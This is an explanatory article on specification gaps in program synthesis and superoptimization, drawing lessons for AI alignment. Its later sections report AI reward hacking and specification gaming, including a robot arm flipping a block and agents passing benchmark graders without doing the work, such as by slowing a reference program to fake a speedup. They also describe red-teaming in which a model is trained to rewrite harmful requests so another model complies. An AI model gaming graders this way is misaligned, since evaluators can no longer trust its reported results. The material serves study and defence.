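# Specification gaps in program synthesis and superoptimization, and their lessons for AI alignment

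## The gap between what is specified and what is wanted

Program synthesis is the automatic construction of a computer program from a *specification*, which describes what the program should do. The specification may be a logical formula, a few pairs of inputs and outputs, a suite of tests or a sentence of English. A *synthesizer* searches a space of possible programs for one that satisfies the specification, meaning a program $P$ such that $\mathrm{Spec}(x, P(x))$ holds for every input $x$.

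The problem dates from 1957, when the logician Alonzo Church asked for a method that would take a requirement on a circuit, written in formal logic, and either produce a circuit that meets it or prove that none exists (quoted in Thomas (2008), *Optimizing Winning Strategies in Regular Infinite Games*). Church's circuits run forever, continually turning inputs into outputs. Finkbeiner's *Synthesis of Reactive Systems* presents the problem as a game in which one player picks the inputs and the other picks the outputs. A strategy for picking outputs that wins against every choice of inputs is a correct circuit. These early methods needed a complete formal specification. *Program Synthesis*, a survey by Gulwani, Polozov and Singh (2017), reports that writing one often proved as hard as writing the program, so researchers turned to examples instead. The most visible result is FlashFill, a Microsoft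 Excel feature that works out a text transformation from a few cells the user has filled in.

Superoptimization starts from a working program and searches for the shortest or fastest program that computes the same function. *Superoptimizer* (Massalin, 1987) introduced the name and the method. Massalin's system took a short piece of machine code and tried every possible sequence of instructions, in order of length, until one matched the original. One test function was signum, which returns 1 for a positive number, −1 for a negative number and 0 for zero. An ordinary compiler turned it into nine instructions. The superoptimizer found a four-instruction version with no conditional jumps, using a trick with the processor's carry flag that few programmers would think of. The original program serves as the specification, so the user has nothing further to write.

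### Specification and intent as sets

*Intent* is the behaviour the user wants, including whatever the user never wrote down. More than one program will usually do. Councilman, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts*, therefore treat intent as a set $U$ of acceptable programs. Let $S$ be the *consistent programs*, meaning all programs in the search space that satisfy the specification as given. The *specification gap* is what remains of $S$ after removing the programs the user would accept:

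$$S \setminus U = \{P : P \text{ satisfies the specification but not the intent}\}.$$

A synthesizer that works perfectly returns a member of $S$, but the user needs a member of $U$. No tool can test membership in $U$ directly, because $U$ exists only in the user's head.

Suppose someone asks for a word that starts with the letter A and receives "a". The answer is correct but useless to a person making an alphabet poster, who had "apple" or "anchor" in mind and saw no need to say so. The example comes from a summary, on the Future of Life Institute's site, of a project by the researcher Long Ouyang. The summary describes synthesizers as "truthful rather than helpful". A search that tries short answers before long ones, as Massalin's does, would reach "a" first.

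A specification can also err in the other direction, by rejecting programs the user would have liked. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) calls a specification *sound* if it does not reject valid implementations and *complete* if it rejects incorrect ones. In these terms, the specification gap is a failure of completeness.

The size of the gap depends on the search space as well as on the formula. Alur, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *Search-based Program Synthesis*, specify the maximum of two integers by three conditions: the result is at least $x$, it is at least $y$, and it equals one of them. Without the last condition, $\max(x,y)+1$ and $\max(x,y)+1000$ also satisfy the specification. But if the synthesizer can build programs only out of $x$, $y$ and if-then-else, every program returns one of its two inputs, so only the true maximum satisfies the remaining two conditions. The missing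 condition could then go unnoticed until someone adds the plus sign to the language, which makes the unwanted programs possible again.

### Verification and validation

Software engineers have long distinguished verification, which checks whether a product meets its specification, from validation, which checks whether the specification was the right one. The usual reference is Boehm (1984), *Verifying and Validating Software Requirements and Design Specifications*. The textbook *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* gives Boehm's phrasing as "am I building the product right?" for verification and "am I building the right product?" for validation.

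Verification means checking whether a program satisfies $S$, which a machine can often do. A *verifier* is software that tries to prove that a candidate program meets the specification on every input. Validation means checking how $S$ relates to $U$, and a machine has much less information for doing that. Lahiri's example is the request "given a list of integers, remove duplicates". For the list [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], one reader expects [1, 2, 3, 4], with a single copy of each number, while another expects [1, 3, 4], with every repeated number removed. Either reading can be written as a precise formula, and a verifier could prove a program correct against it even if the user meant the other one. As Lahiri puts it, there is no oracle for the correctness of a specification other than the user.

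Lahiri is concerned about code that language models write from short prompts and that people accept with little or no review. This practice makes the old problem of specifying what is wanted more pressing. Formal proof does not remove the problem, because it moves the need for precision from the code to the specification. *The Specification Spectrum*, an essay on the same trend, points out that a proof of correctness first requires a flawless specification, which for a messy real application may be longer and harder to write than the application itself.

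### Four ways for an unwanted program to get through

It helps to know where a failure came from, because a repair that works for one source may do nothing for another.

The most familiar source of this gap is *too few examples*. Gulwani and colleagues consider a FlashFill user who supplies a single pair, "John Smith" and "Smith, J." The program space may contain millions of programs consistent with that pair, most of which overfit it. One such program might print "Smith, J." for every input. More examples help here, since each one can eliminate programs from $S$.

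They help much less when the specification omits something. Finkbeiner describes an arbiter, a circuit that shares a resource between two clients. The formula requires that the arbiter never grant access to both clients at once, and that every request be met by a grant at that moment or later. A circuit can satisfy this by ignoring the requests and granting access to each client in turn, forever. That may be acceptable, but if the designer wanted grants only in response to requests, checking against the formula won't expose the problem. The circuit satisfies the formula on every possible input, so the designer has to add a condition to the formula.

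Sometimes the specification is right but *the checker is wrong* and accepts programs outside $S$. The first version of Massalin's superoptimizer compared two programs by a full logical analysis and tested about 40 candidates per second. The later version ran each candidate on selected inputs and compared its outputs with those of the original program. For the signum function, the inputs were −1000, 0 and 456, followed by every integer from −1024 to 1024. This raised the speed to 50,000 candidates per second, but it also meant that a program could pass while differing from the original on an untested input. Massalin inspected the short results by hand and had yet to find an incorrect one, which is reassuring for programs of a dozen instructions but is little evidence about longer ones.

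The remaining source is *false assumptions about the environment*. The program satisfies the specification in the environment the designer modelled, but it runs in an environment that differs from that model.

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) gives some idea of how these last three look in practice. It examined three systems, each running across several computers and each with a machine-checked proof of correctness, and found 16 bugs. Two were in the specifications. Three were in the verification tools and their supporting files, and one of these let the tool report success on incorrect programs if an operating-system signal arrived at the wrong moment. The other eleven were in the thin layer of unproved code between the verified program and the outside world, where the proofs' assumptions did not hold.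 One server, for instance, assumed that a single call to the operating system would return a client's whole request, and it crashed when only part of the request had arrived.

Fonseca and colleagues studied only three research prototypes and concentrated on the implementations and specifications, so the proportions should not be read as rates. In more than eight months of looking, they found no bugs in the protocols that the proofs covered, while mature unverified systems have many such bugs. The errors they did find were at the boundaries of what had been verified.

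People wrote those systems, moreover, and then proved them correct. Nobody was searching for programs that would pass the proof and fail in use.

### The same gap in trained AI systems

*Specification gaming* is behaviour that meets an objective as literally stated but defeats its purpose. The term spread through a public list of cases that the AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna started in April 2018 with about 30 entries. The list had around 60 by 2020. That year *Specification gaming*, an article by Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind (now Google DeepMind), set out the definition and some causes. One of its cases, from a 2017 experiment, is simple enough to analyse in full.

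The designers wanted a simulated robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. They trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts itself to collect more of a numerical reward. They based the reward on the height of the red block's bottom face while the arm was not touching the block. The arm learned to turn the block upside down where it lay, which raises that face and is much easier than stacking. Krakovna and colleagues note that a fuller specification would also have required the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and the bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block.

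The request, the wish and the result are related here in the same way as in the letter-A case. High-reward behaviours form the set $S$, stacking behaviours form the set $U$, and flipping the block belongs to $S \setminus U$ because the designers left out conditions that seemed too obvious to state. The learning algorithm worked correctly, as did the synthesizer when it returned "a". However, trained models differ from synthesizers in ways that affect the remedies.

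Rewards add a complication because they come in degrees, whereas a logical specification is either met or not. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) adapts the idea to rewards by comparing a proxy reward $\tilde{R}$, which the system optimizes, with a true reward $R$, which represents what people want. *Reward hacking* occurs when optimizing $\tilde{R}$ leads to poor performance on $R$, and a proxy is *unhackable* if raising the expected return on $\tilde{R}$ can never lower the expected return on $R$. The term "reward hacking" is used more loosely elsewhere. The online essay *Confusion around the term reward hacking* distinguishes exploiting a faulty reward during training from gaming a task, and warns that a model that games a task may not have learned to do so from a faulty reward.

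### Why stronger search makes each gap matter more

Krakovna and colleagues observe that when a task is even slightly misspecified, a very good algorithm can find an intricate solution far from the intended one, while a poorer algorithm would miss that solution and end up closer to the intent. The same reasoning applies to program synthesizers.

If the program space stays fixed, stronger search finds more of the programs that meet the specification but aren't wanted, without adding to their number. In practice the space usually grows too, and a richer language contains more programs that fit a few examples by coincidence, just as including the plus sign allowed $\max(x,y)+1$.

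When a specification omits a condition, a search that minimizes cost is more likely than chance to return a program that violates it. Take a program that does everything the user wants. If some of its instructions serve only a purpose the specification leaves out, deleting them lowers its cost and keeps it in $S$. A weak optimizer may never find the deletion, but a perfect one always will, so the lowest-cost program in $S$ tends to lie in the gap whenever the omitted behaviour adds to the cost.

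The more candidates a search tries, the more likely a flawed test is to accept a wrong program. Suppose a test wrongly passes one candidate in a hundred million. At the 40 candidates per second of Massalin's first version, an hour's search covers 144,000 programs, and the chance of a false acceptance is about one in 700. At 50,000 per second, an hour's search covers 180 million, and the same test should wrongly accept about two.

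Assumptions about the environment fail for a related reason. The programmers in the study by Fonseca and colleagues broke theirs by accident, but a system that scores better when an assumption fails has an incentive to break it. Krakovna and colleagues imagine a traffic-routing system whose designers assumed that the road infrastructure had no security holes.

Strong search is still desirable when the specification is right, because it can produce results like Move 37. The Go program AlphaGo played this move against Lee Sedol, and it surprised human experts and proved pivotal in the game. Krakovna and colleagues place Move 37 and the flipped Lego block at opposite ends of one spectrum, and admit they have no objective way to tell the two kinds of surprise apart.

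## Synthesis guided by counterexamples

A specification usually covers far more inputs than any search could test one by one. A pair of 32-bit integers has $2^{64}$ possible values, and a program that gets the first million right may fail on the next. Polgreen, Abboud and Kroening (2020), in *CounterExample Guided Neural Synthesis*, write the synthesis problem as

$$\exists P\; \forall x\; \sigma(P, x),$$

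which reads: there is a program $P$ such that, for every input $x$, the specification $\sigma$ holds. The difficulty comes from having "there is" and "for every" in the same formula. Solvers, which are programs that look for values satisfying a logical formula, cope much better with one at a time. They can find a program that works on ten particular inputs, and they can find an input that breaks a particular program.

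*Counterexample-guided inductive synthesis*, or CEGIS, alternates between these two easier problems. ("Inductive" here means generalizing from examples.) The loop keeps a finite set $E$ of inputs and runs as follows:

1. Put one random input into $E$.
2. Search for a program $P$ that satisfies the specification on every input in $E$. If there is none, stop and report that no program in the search space meets the specification.
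3. Pass $P$ to the verifier, which searches for an input $c$ on which $P$ violates the specification.
4. If the verifier proves that no such input exists, return $P$.
5. Otherwise add $c$, the counterexample, to $E$ and go back to step 2.

In step 3, the verifier negates the specification and looks for an $x$ that makes $\sigma(P, x)$ false. If it proves that no such $x$ exists, $P$ is correct on every input. If it finds a counterexample $c$, this usually eliminates many candidates besides $P$, because every program that fails on $c$ is ruled out.

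### Sketch

CEGIS comes from Sketch, a programming language that Solar-Lezama, Tancau and colleagues introduced in *Combinatorial Sketching for Finite Programs* in 2006. Sketch was also the subject of Solar-Lezama's 2008 doctoral thesis. The programmer writes a partial program with holes marked `??`, and a simple, slow program that does the same job. The synthesizer fills the holes with constants so that the two programs always give the same output. Both programs are part of the specification. The slow program defines what the result must do, and the partial program limits what it may look like. *Syntax-Guided Synthesis*, by Alur, Bodik and colleagues, generalizes this idea, with a logical formula for the behaviour and a template for the code.

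Suppose a programmer wants to isolate the lowest 0 in a binary word, so that 01010011 gives 00000100. The slow program checks the bits one at a time. The programmer half remembers a faster trick that adds something, negates and takes a bitwise "and", so they write `~(x + ??) & (x + ??)`, where each `??` is a hole for an unknown constant. Sketch fills the holes with 0 and 1 in less than a second.

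The method relies on the empirical hypothesis that, for most partial programs, a few well-chosen inputs are enough to determine a correct completion (Solar-Lezama, 2012, *Program sketching*). For example, code that removes an item from a doubly linked list must handle the common case, an item in the middle, and a few awkward ones, such as the first item, the last item and a list of length one. A program that handles all of these probably handles every input. The programmer doesn't have to think of the awkward cases, because the verifier finds them as counterexamples.

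This works surprisingly well. A single partial program can easily have more than $2^{300}$ candidates, yet Sketch tried only 600 to find the values of more than 1,024 32-bit constants for one version of the AES cipher. But the hypothesis can fail. In another test, the synthesizer had to fill in a blank lookup table for adding two 4-bit numbers. Each counterexample gave information about only one entry, so the loop needed 256 rounds, one for each input.

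Superoptimizers also start from a reference program, and two of them, Souper and STOKE, feed counterexamples back into their search.

### When the loop stops, and what it has proved

Each round eliminates at least the candidate that just failed. It also adds a new input to $E$, because the candidate already worked on every input there. The loop therefore ends if there are finitely many candidates or finitely many inputs, provided that the searches inside it end.

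If there are infinitely many candidates and infinitely many inputs, the synthesis loop may run forever. Solar-Lezama gives the example of a hole for an integer whose $i$-th binary digit must equal $i \bmod 2$ for every $i$. No integer has digits that alternate without end. But for any finite set of positions, some integer has the right digits, so the search always finds another candidate and the verifier always finds another failure. Sketch avoids this by capping the size of the constants it considers.

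It also caps the inputs, so its guarantee holds only within the bound the programmer has set. In *Satisfiability-Based Methods for Reactive Synthesis from Safety Specifications*, Bloem, Egly and colleagues (2016) describe synthesized systems as correct by construction, but note that this eliminates the need for debugging only if the specification expresses the design intent "correctly and completely".

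Let $S_E$ be the set of programs that satisfy the specification on the inputs in $E$. Every program in $S$ is also in $S_E$, and each counterexample shrinks $S_E$ towards $S$. When the loop ends, the program it returns is in $S$. No step checks whether that program is also in $U$, the set of programs the user would accept, so the loop doesn't guarantee that it is.

### The maximum of two numbers

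Suppose the user wants the maximum function from the previous section but writes only two of the three clauses of its specification, $P(x,y) \ge x$ and $P(x,y) \ge y$. The synthesizer can use $x$, $y$, addition, absolute value, comparisons and if-then-else.

The synthesizer first proposes the program that returns $x$. The verifier finds the counterexample $(0,1)$, where the program returns 0, which is less than $y$. The next candidate returns $y$ and fails on $(1,0)$, where it returns 0, which is less than $x$. The third candidate, $|x| + |y|$, returns 1 on both inputs, which satisfies the specification. The verifier then proves that this candidate has no counterexamples, because $|x|$ is at least $x$ and $|y|$ is at least 0, so the sum is at least $x$, and by the same argument it is at least $y$. The loop therefore returns $|x| + |y|$ as correct, although this program returns 5 on $(2,3)$.

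The procedure has worked correctly. If the synthesizer had proposed $x + y$ instead, which also fits both inputs, the verifier would have rejected it on $(-1,0)$, where it returns $-1$. But $(2,3)$ isn't a counterexample to $|x| + |y|$, because the output, 5, is at least 2 and at least 3. More rounds, a faster solver or better inputs would make no difference, because an input is a counterexample only if the specification forbids the program's output on it.

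Suppose the user sees the 5 and adds the missing clause, "$P(x,y)$ is $x$ or $y$". The pair $(2,3)$ then becomes a counterexample. The three inputs collected so far require the outputs 1, 1 and 3, and "if $x \ge y$ then $x$ else $y$" produces all three. Some wrong programs also produce them, such as "if $x = 1$ then $x$ else $y$", but the verifier can refute every one, since the maximum is the only function that satisfies all three clauses.

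The counterexample loop revises a program that works on a sample of inputs until it meets the specification. But the mismatch between the specification and the intent remained until a person looked at an output and objected to it.

### What an oracle can answer

A verifier is only one possible source of information about a program. Jha and Seshia (2015), in *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning*, treat CEGIS as one member of a larger family, *oracle-guided inductive synthesis*. An *oracle* is any source of answers the synthesizer can consult, and the learner, the part that proposes programs, has no access to the specification except through the oracle. An example is a piece of program behaviour, such as an input paired with an output. It is positive if a correct program could behave that way and negative if none could. The theory lists seven common types of query:

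| Query | What the learner sends | What comes back |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | An example | Its label, positive or negative |
| Positive witness | Nothing | A positive example |
| Negative witness | Nothing | A negative example |
| Counterexample | A candidate | An example that refutes it, if the oracle can find one |
| Correctness | A candidate | Confirmation that it is correct, or a counterexample |
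| Crafted correctness | A candidate and a specification the learner has made up | The same, judged by that specification |
| Distinguishing input | A candidate and some examples it fits | A different program that fits them too and an example on which the two disagree, or confirmation that no such program exists |

Jha and Seshia model standard CEGIS with positive witnesses and counterexample queries. A correctness query certifies the candidate if it returns no counterexample. A counterexample query is similar, but it may return none only because the oracle failed to find the error.

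Distinguishing inputs are useful when a complete specification is missing or impractical to check, as when researchers reconstructed what deliberately obscured malware does. They would also have helped in the maximum example. Given $|x| + |y|$ and the two inputs it had passed, the oracle could have replied with the true maximum and the input $(2,3)$, on which the first program returns 5 and the second returns 3. Someone still has to say which output is right, so the oracle has to be a person or something else with information about the intent.

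Better counterexamples might also improve the loop. Programmers find small failing inputs easier to debug than large ones, and a synthesizer might benefit from them too. *Are There Good Mistakes?* (Jha and Seshia, 2014) tests this idea mathematically. It compares versions of CEGIS by *synthesis power*, meaning the classes of programs within which the loop is sure to settle eventually on the correct one. The versions can differ only on infinite classes, because the loop always succeeds when there are finitely many candidates.

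Their example is a program that must recognize the points of a rectangle with corners at $(-1,-1)$ and $(1,1)$, where the candidates are all rectangles on the integer grid. If the verifier always returns the counterexample nearest the origin, the sequence $(0,2)$, $(0,-2)$, $(2,0)$, $(-2,0)$ determines the four sides and the loop finishes. An arbitrary counterexample might be a thousand units away, which barely narrows down where the sides are. The loop can still learn the rectangle, because the learner also receives positive examples, and the smallest rectangle containing them will eventually be the right one.

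A general theorem shows that minimal counterexamples add no synthesis power. If some learner succeeds with the smallest counterexamples, then some learner succeeds with arbitrary ones. The theorem covers whether the loop eventually succeeds, but not how long it takes.

With *history-bounded* counterexamples, the verifier may only return a counterexample smaller than some positive example the learner has already seen. Engineers in industry do something similar when they simulate a design for about as long as its known correct runs last, hoping that errors will show up by then. Jha and Seshia proved that this restriction allows the loop to learn some classes that ordinary CEGIS cannot, but prevents it from learning others that ordinary CEGIS can.

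The 2015 theory explains this by the learner's memory. With unlimited memory, the restricted loop is strictly weaker, as expected, because the verifier withholds large counterexamples. With finite memory, neither version dominates, because the verifier's replies in the restricted loop depend on which positive examples have already appeared, and so can carry information about them that the learner may have had to discard.

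Jha and Seshia also show that, for finite classes, the number of counterexamples needed is at least the *teaching dimension* of the class, the smallest number of examples with which a teacher could single out any program in it. The blank addition table is close to the worst case, because no entry can be inferred from the others.

All of this is about reaching $S$ by a better route. A verifier that returned ideal counterexamples would still have accepted $|x| + |y|$.

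### When the verifier is incomplete

The guarantee in step 4 requires a verifier that can always determine whether a candidate program meets the specification, and for many programs no such tool exists. The resulting failure depends on whether the verifier accepts incorrect programs or fails to prove correct ones.

A bounded verifier accepts an incorrect program if the program's errors occur only on inputs beyond the bound. Solar-Lezama and colleagues synthesized a fast algorithm for multiplying large integers, and Sketch proved it correct for numbers of one small, fixed size. They stated that the code works for any size but left a mechanical proof to future work. CEGIS can also use automatic test generation instead of a verifier, but then the program it returns has only passed those tests.

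The opposite problem arises with tools that never accept a wrong answer but often fail to prove a right one. *Invariant Synthesis for Incomplete Verification Engines* (Neider, Garg and colleagues, 2017) studies this problem for loop invariants, which are statements that stay true each time a program goes round a loop and that a verifier needs to prove the program correct. For programs that manipulate lists and trees, the proofs are often in a logic that no algorithm can fully decide, so the verifier translates the question into a simpler logic. A proof in the simpler logic also holds in the original, but a failed proof may yield a counterexample that exists only in the simpler logic. A learner that trusted such a counterexample could discard a correct invariant.

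Neider and colleagues have the verifier return the reason for the failure instead. If it could not prove that some statement holds after a piece of code, it can't prove any stronger statement there either, so the learner can skip those. The loop then always finds an invariant that the verifier can prove, if one exists. It now searches for what this verifier can prove, which is less than everything that is true, but this is safe here because whatever the verifier proves is true.

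An unreliable proposer does much less harm than an unreliable verifier. Polgreen and colleagues used a neural network to suggest programs and a solver to check them. The network's suggestions came with no guarantees, but every program the solver approved was correct. Feeding counterexamples back to the network nearly doubled the number of problems it could solve.

Liu, Sala and colleagues (2026), in *Counterexample Guided Learning in the Large using Reasoning Agents*, did the same with large language models. The task was to recover a hidden regular expression, a compact pattern that describes a set of strings, from strings labelled as matching or not. The checker was perfect, because an exact procedure can decide whether two regular expressions match the same strings. On the hardest problems, success rose from 3.2% with ordinary prompting to 38.1% with the full system in one collection, and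 from 38.9% to 74.1% in another. The counterexamples don't account for all of the improvement, since the system also had the model reflect on its errors. It also needed a repair step because the language models, unlike a solver in step 2, sometimes proposed patterns that contradicted examples already in the prompt.

### Adversarial training

AI developers run a loop much like CEGIS. In *red-teaming*, people or programs search for prompts that make a model misbehave. In *adversarial training*, developers then train the model on the prompts that worked and start the search again. The model corresponds to the candidate program, the attacker to the verifier, and a successful attack to the counterexample.

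In Jha and Seshia's terms, however, the attacker can answer counterexample queries but not correctness queries. If the attacker finds nothing, the model may be safe or the attacker may just be weak. No formula defines a harmful reply, so another model usually has to classify the replies. Retraining also doesn't guarantee, as step 2 does, that the next candidate handles every counterexample found so far.

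*CHASE* (Markasserithodi, Joshi et al., 2026) shows each of these differences in practice. The researchers trained one language model to rewrite harmful requests so that a second model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, would comply, and then trained the second model to refuse the rewrites that had succeeded. They gave the first model no known jailbreaks (prompts people use to get around a model's safety training), so they could test the second model on five published attack methods that had played no part in the training.

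Harm scores ranged from 0 to 1, with 0 for a refusal and higher scores for more specific and convincing replies. One round of attack and repair cut the average score across the five methods and two sets of harmful requests by 43%. The score for PAIR, a method that rewrites its prompt in response to the model's refusals, fell by only 20–28%. The design allows for further rounds, but nothing in it indicates how many would be enough.

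The detailed results were more mixed than the average. After the first stage of retraining, the model refused only 48% of the successful rewrites, and its refusals became consistent after a second stage. After the full round, 27.8% of a standard set of hand-written jailbreaks still worked. On one of the two sets of harmful requests, translating the request into a language such as Zulu scored 0.040 against the original model and 0.115 against the repaired one, so the repair slightly weakened an existing defence. The model still answered all 100 ordinary requests in one test, but its score on a test of general conversation fell from 7.42 to 5.50.

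The attacker's own specification could also have a gap. If the reward had depended only on avoiding a refusal, the attacker could have earned it by rewriting a harmful request into a harmless one. Markasserithodi and colleagues therefore multiplied the score for avoiding a refusal by a score for how well the reply served the original request. A solver's counterexample doesn't need this precaution, because anyone can run the program on that input and see it fail.

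Training an attacker to succeed more often can also narrow the range of attacks it finds. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) trained an attacker and a defender against each other for 12 rounds in each of three runs, rewarding the attacker only for success. By the end, the attacker's success rate on its first try against the original defender had risen by between 58 and 81 percentage points. The variety of its attacks, measured by how much its prompts for the same harmful request differed in meaning, had fallen to between 61% and 63% of the starting level. In two of the runs variety rose at first, so a shorter experiment could have suggested the opposite. The test used only 26 harmful requests, but the result is what one would expect when the hundredth version of an attack gets the same reward as the first. The defender then gets more counterexamples from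 fewer kinds of failure. A complete verifier, by contrast, searches every input in every round, however many failures of the same kind it has already found.

The same kind of loop can repair the specification. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) applied it to the automatic graders that score AI agents on computing tasks. They first examined 1,968 tasks and found 323 that leading models could pass without doing the work. In their loop, one model looks for such a cheat, a second changes the grader to reject it, and a third attempts the task honestly to check that the grader still accepts real solutions. A counterexample here is a whole program in $S \setminus U$, as $|x| + |y|$ was in the maximum example, and the change to the grader corresponds to the clause the user added there.

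Letting the attacking model read the grader's code helped it a great deal. On one task, the grade depended on how much faster the submitted program ran than a reference program. An attacker with the code slowed the reference program down and got a reported speedup of 93,862 times. No attacker found this trick in 49 attempts without the code.

The loop runs for at most ten rounds of attack and repair on each task. If three attacks in a row fail, it stops early, and Zhong and colleagues call the task "robust against the current hacker". They then tested the repaired graders with a stronger model than the one in the loop. On KernelBench, where agents write fast code for graphics processors, the repairs reduced the stronger model's rate of successful attacks from 76% to 0%. On 77 varied tasks from Terminal Bench, the rate fell from 39% to 17%. When the researchers described known cheats to the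 model, the rate on those tasks fell only from 50% to 39%.

Repairs can also make a grader too strict. For KernelBench, the researchers saved time by checking each change against a single reference solution instead of having a model attempt the task. The repaired grader still accepted that solution, but it now rejected a legitimate way of loading compiled code, which the reference solution did not use.

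## Superoptimizers: finding a cheaper program that does the same thing

The user in the maximum example forgot a clause. A user who already has a working program seems safe from that mistake, because the program gives an output for every input, including those the user never thought about. But whether a superoptimizer leaves a specification gap depends on what counts as doing "the same thing" as this *reference program*. For machine code, the usual definition is

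$$\forall s \in I:\quad \mathrm{out}_L(R, s) = \mathrm{out}_L(T, s).$$

Here $T$ is the reference program, $R$ is the proposed replacement, and $s$ is a starting state of the machine, meaning the contents of its memory and registers (the processor's small storage slots). $I$ is the set of starting states that can legally occur. $L$ is the set of *live outputs*, the registers and memory whose final values must match. Both $I$ and $L$ depend on the code around $T$ and can't be determined from $T$ alone. A mistake in either can lead the search to a program the user would not accept.

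### Live outputs

Massalin's four-instruction signum program shows why the definition needs $L$. The number $x$ arrives in a register called d0, and the answer ends up in d1. The carry flag is a single bit that stores the carry or borrow from the last addition or subtraction. The program works as follows:

1. Add d0 to itself. This moves the sign bit of $x$ into the carry flag, which is now 1 if $x$ is negative and 0 otherwise.
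2. Subtract d1 and the carry from d1. Whatever d1 held before, it now holds −1 if $x$ is negative and 0 otherwise.
3. Subtract d0 and the carry from zero and store the result in d0. The carry is now 1 unless $x$ was 0.
4. Add d1 and the carry to d1, which now holds −1, 0 or 1.

For $x = 5$, d1 correctly ends up holding 1, but d0, which held 5, now holds −10. The short program is safe only if no later code reads $x$ from d0.

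*EquiBench* (2025), a test of how well language models judge whether two programs are equivalent, uses the standard convention that two assembly programs are equivalent if they leave the same values in the specified output registers, even if they differ elsewhere. Listing too many outputs as live rules out good replacements, such as the four-instruction signum if d0 is listed, while listing too few allows bad ones. Suppose a function copies a password into memory, checks it, and then overwrites the copy with zeros. If that memory isn't listed as live, a perfect superoptimizer will delete the overwriting, because it affects no listed output.

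A replacement program may have to meet requirements besides producing the same final values. *EPSO* (2025) optimizes BPF programs, which run inside an operating system's kernel. The kernel checks each program before loading it and rejects any that breaks its safety rules. EPSO therefore checks candidates against these rules before checking them for equivalence to the original.

Shypula, Yin and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Superoptimize Real-World Programs*, needed to know the live outputs of thousands of functions from GitHub, too many to annotate by hand. They inferred them by compiling each function twice with gcc, a widely used C compiler, once without optimization and once at the aggressive level -O3. They began by treating every register as live, then removed any register in which the two versions left different values, since two correct compilations should agree on every live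 output. They then discarded every function that, judged by the remaining outputs, behaved like an empty program or one that always returns 0 or 1.

### Legal inputs

Most random starting states make no sense for a given program. If a register should hold the address of an array, a random 64-bit number will almost certainly point to memory the program may not touch. STOKE, the superoptimizer for x86 machine code described in *Stochastic Superoptimization* (Schkufza, Sharma and Aiken, 2013), therefore requires its user to give a range of legal values for every input that the program uses to form an address. It also records which addresses the reference program uses on each test and penalizes a replacement for using any others. If the user's range is too narrow, the tests never cover the legal inputs outside it.

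An optimizer can sometimes test an assumption while the program runs instead of relying on it. *Super-Analysis for Aggressive yet Scalable Compiler Optimization* (Ebrahimzadeh and Shaikhha, 2026) describes ODeSSy, a tool that does this when removing safety checks from compiled code. A typical safety check stops the program if an array index is out of bounds. ODeSSy deletes a check if a solver proves that it can never fail. Many checks inside loops can fail, but only on unusual inputs, such as an array shorter than expected. For these, the solver looks for a condition that is quick to test and guarantees that the checks cannot fail. The compiled program tests the condition once, before the loop. If the condition holds, the program runs a fast copy of the loop without the checks. Otherwise, it runs the original loop. This made one data compressor four times as fast, and on an unusual input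 the program loses only the speedup.

Other assumptions are harder to test. ODeSSy works on the internal code of LLVM, a compiler framework used for C, Swift, Rust, Julia and other languages. In LLVM, two uses of a value read from uninitialized memory may get different numbers, so a proof that an index is within bounds can fail if the array's length comes from such memory. ODeSSy assumes by default that callers pass initialized memory. With this assumption it removes 9 of the 16 checks in Julia's standard matrix multiplication, and without it only 3. Ebrahimzadeh and Shaikhha argue that the assumption fails only in programs that the source language already rejects or leaves undefined. This is reasonable, but someone else must still ensure that the memory is initialized.

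### STOKE

Massalin's exhaustive search took several hours to reach programs of 12 instructions. It skipped any sequence containing a piece that a shorter piece could replace, since such a sequence can't be the shortest. Even so, it had to limit itself to between 10 and 15 kinds of instruction, according to Schkufza and colleagues, while 64-bit x86 has nearly 400. STOKE gives up the guarantee of finding the shortest program and searches at random, guided by a cost that combines correctness and performance:

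$$c(R) = \mathrm{eq}(R) + \mathrm{perf}(R).$$

The term $\mathrm{eq}(R)$ is zero if the replacement is equivalent to the reference program and positive otherwise. The term $\mathrm{perf}(R)$ is lower for faster programs. STOKE estimates speed by adding up the average time each instruction takes.

The obvious way to compute $\mathrm{eq}(R)$ is to call a formal verifier on every candidate. But the verifier managed fewer than 100 checks a second, while STOKE's emulator could run nearly 500,000 test cases a second. With 32 tests per candidate, that is about 15,000 candidates. A verifier's yes or no also gives a random search nothing to follow, because a program with one wrong bit gets the same answer as complete nonsense. STOKE therefore uses a proxy during the search:

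$$\mathrm{eq}'(R) = \sum_{t=1}^{32} \big[\, \mathrm{reg}(R,t) + \mathrm{mem}(R,t) + \mathrm{err}(R,t) \,\big].$$

The terms $\mathrm{reg}$ and $\mathrm{mem}$ are *Hamming distances*. They count the bits in which the candidate's live registers and live memory differ from the reference program's on test $t$. If the reference program returns 0110 and the candidate returns 0111, the distance is 1. The term $\mathrm{err}$ adds a penalty for illegal memory accesses, floating-point exceptions and reads of undefined values.

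The search then runs as follows:

1. Run the reference program on 32 generated inputs and record the outputs.
2. Start from some sequence of instructions, with room for up to 50.
3. Make a random change: replace an operation, replace one of its operands, swap two instructions, or replace or delete a whole instruction.
4. Run the new program on the tests and compute its cost.
5. Keep the change with probability
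$$\min\big(1,\; e^{-\beta\,(c(\text{new}) - c(\text{old}))}\big),$$
and otherwise undo it. Return to step 3.
6. Whenever a program passes all the tests, call the verifier. If it finds an input on which the two programs differ, add that input to the tests.
7. When time runs out, take the verified programs with the lowest costs, measure how long they really take, and return the fastest.

Step 5 always keeps an improvement and sometimes keeps a change for the worse, which lets the search escape from programs that no single change can improve. With STOKE's setting of $\beta = 0.1$, a change that raises the cost by 10 has a 37% chance of surviving, and one that raises it by 50 has less than a 1% chance. (The published formula prints a quotient of the two costs, but the difference follows from the definitions around it.)

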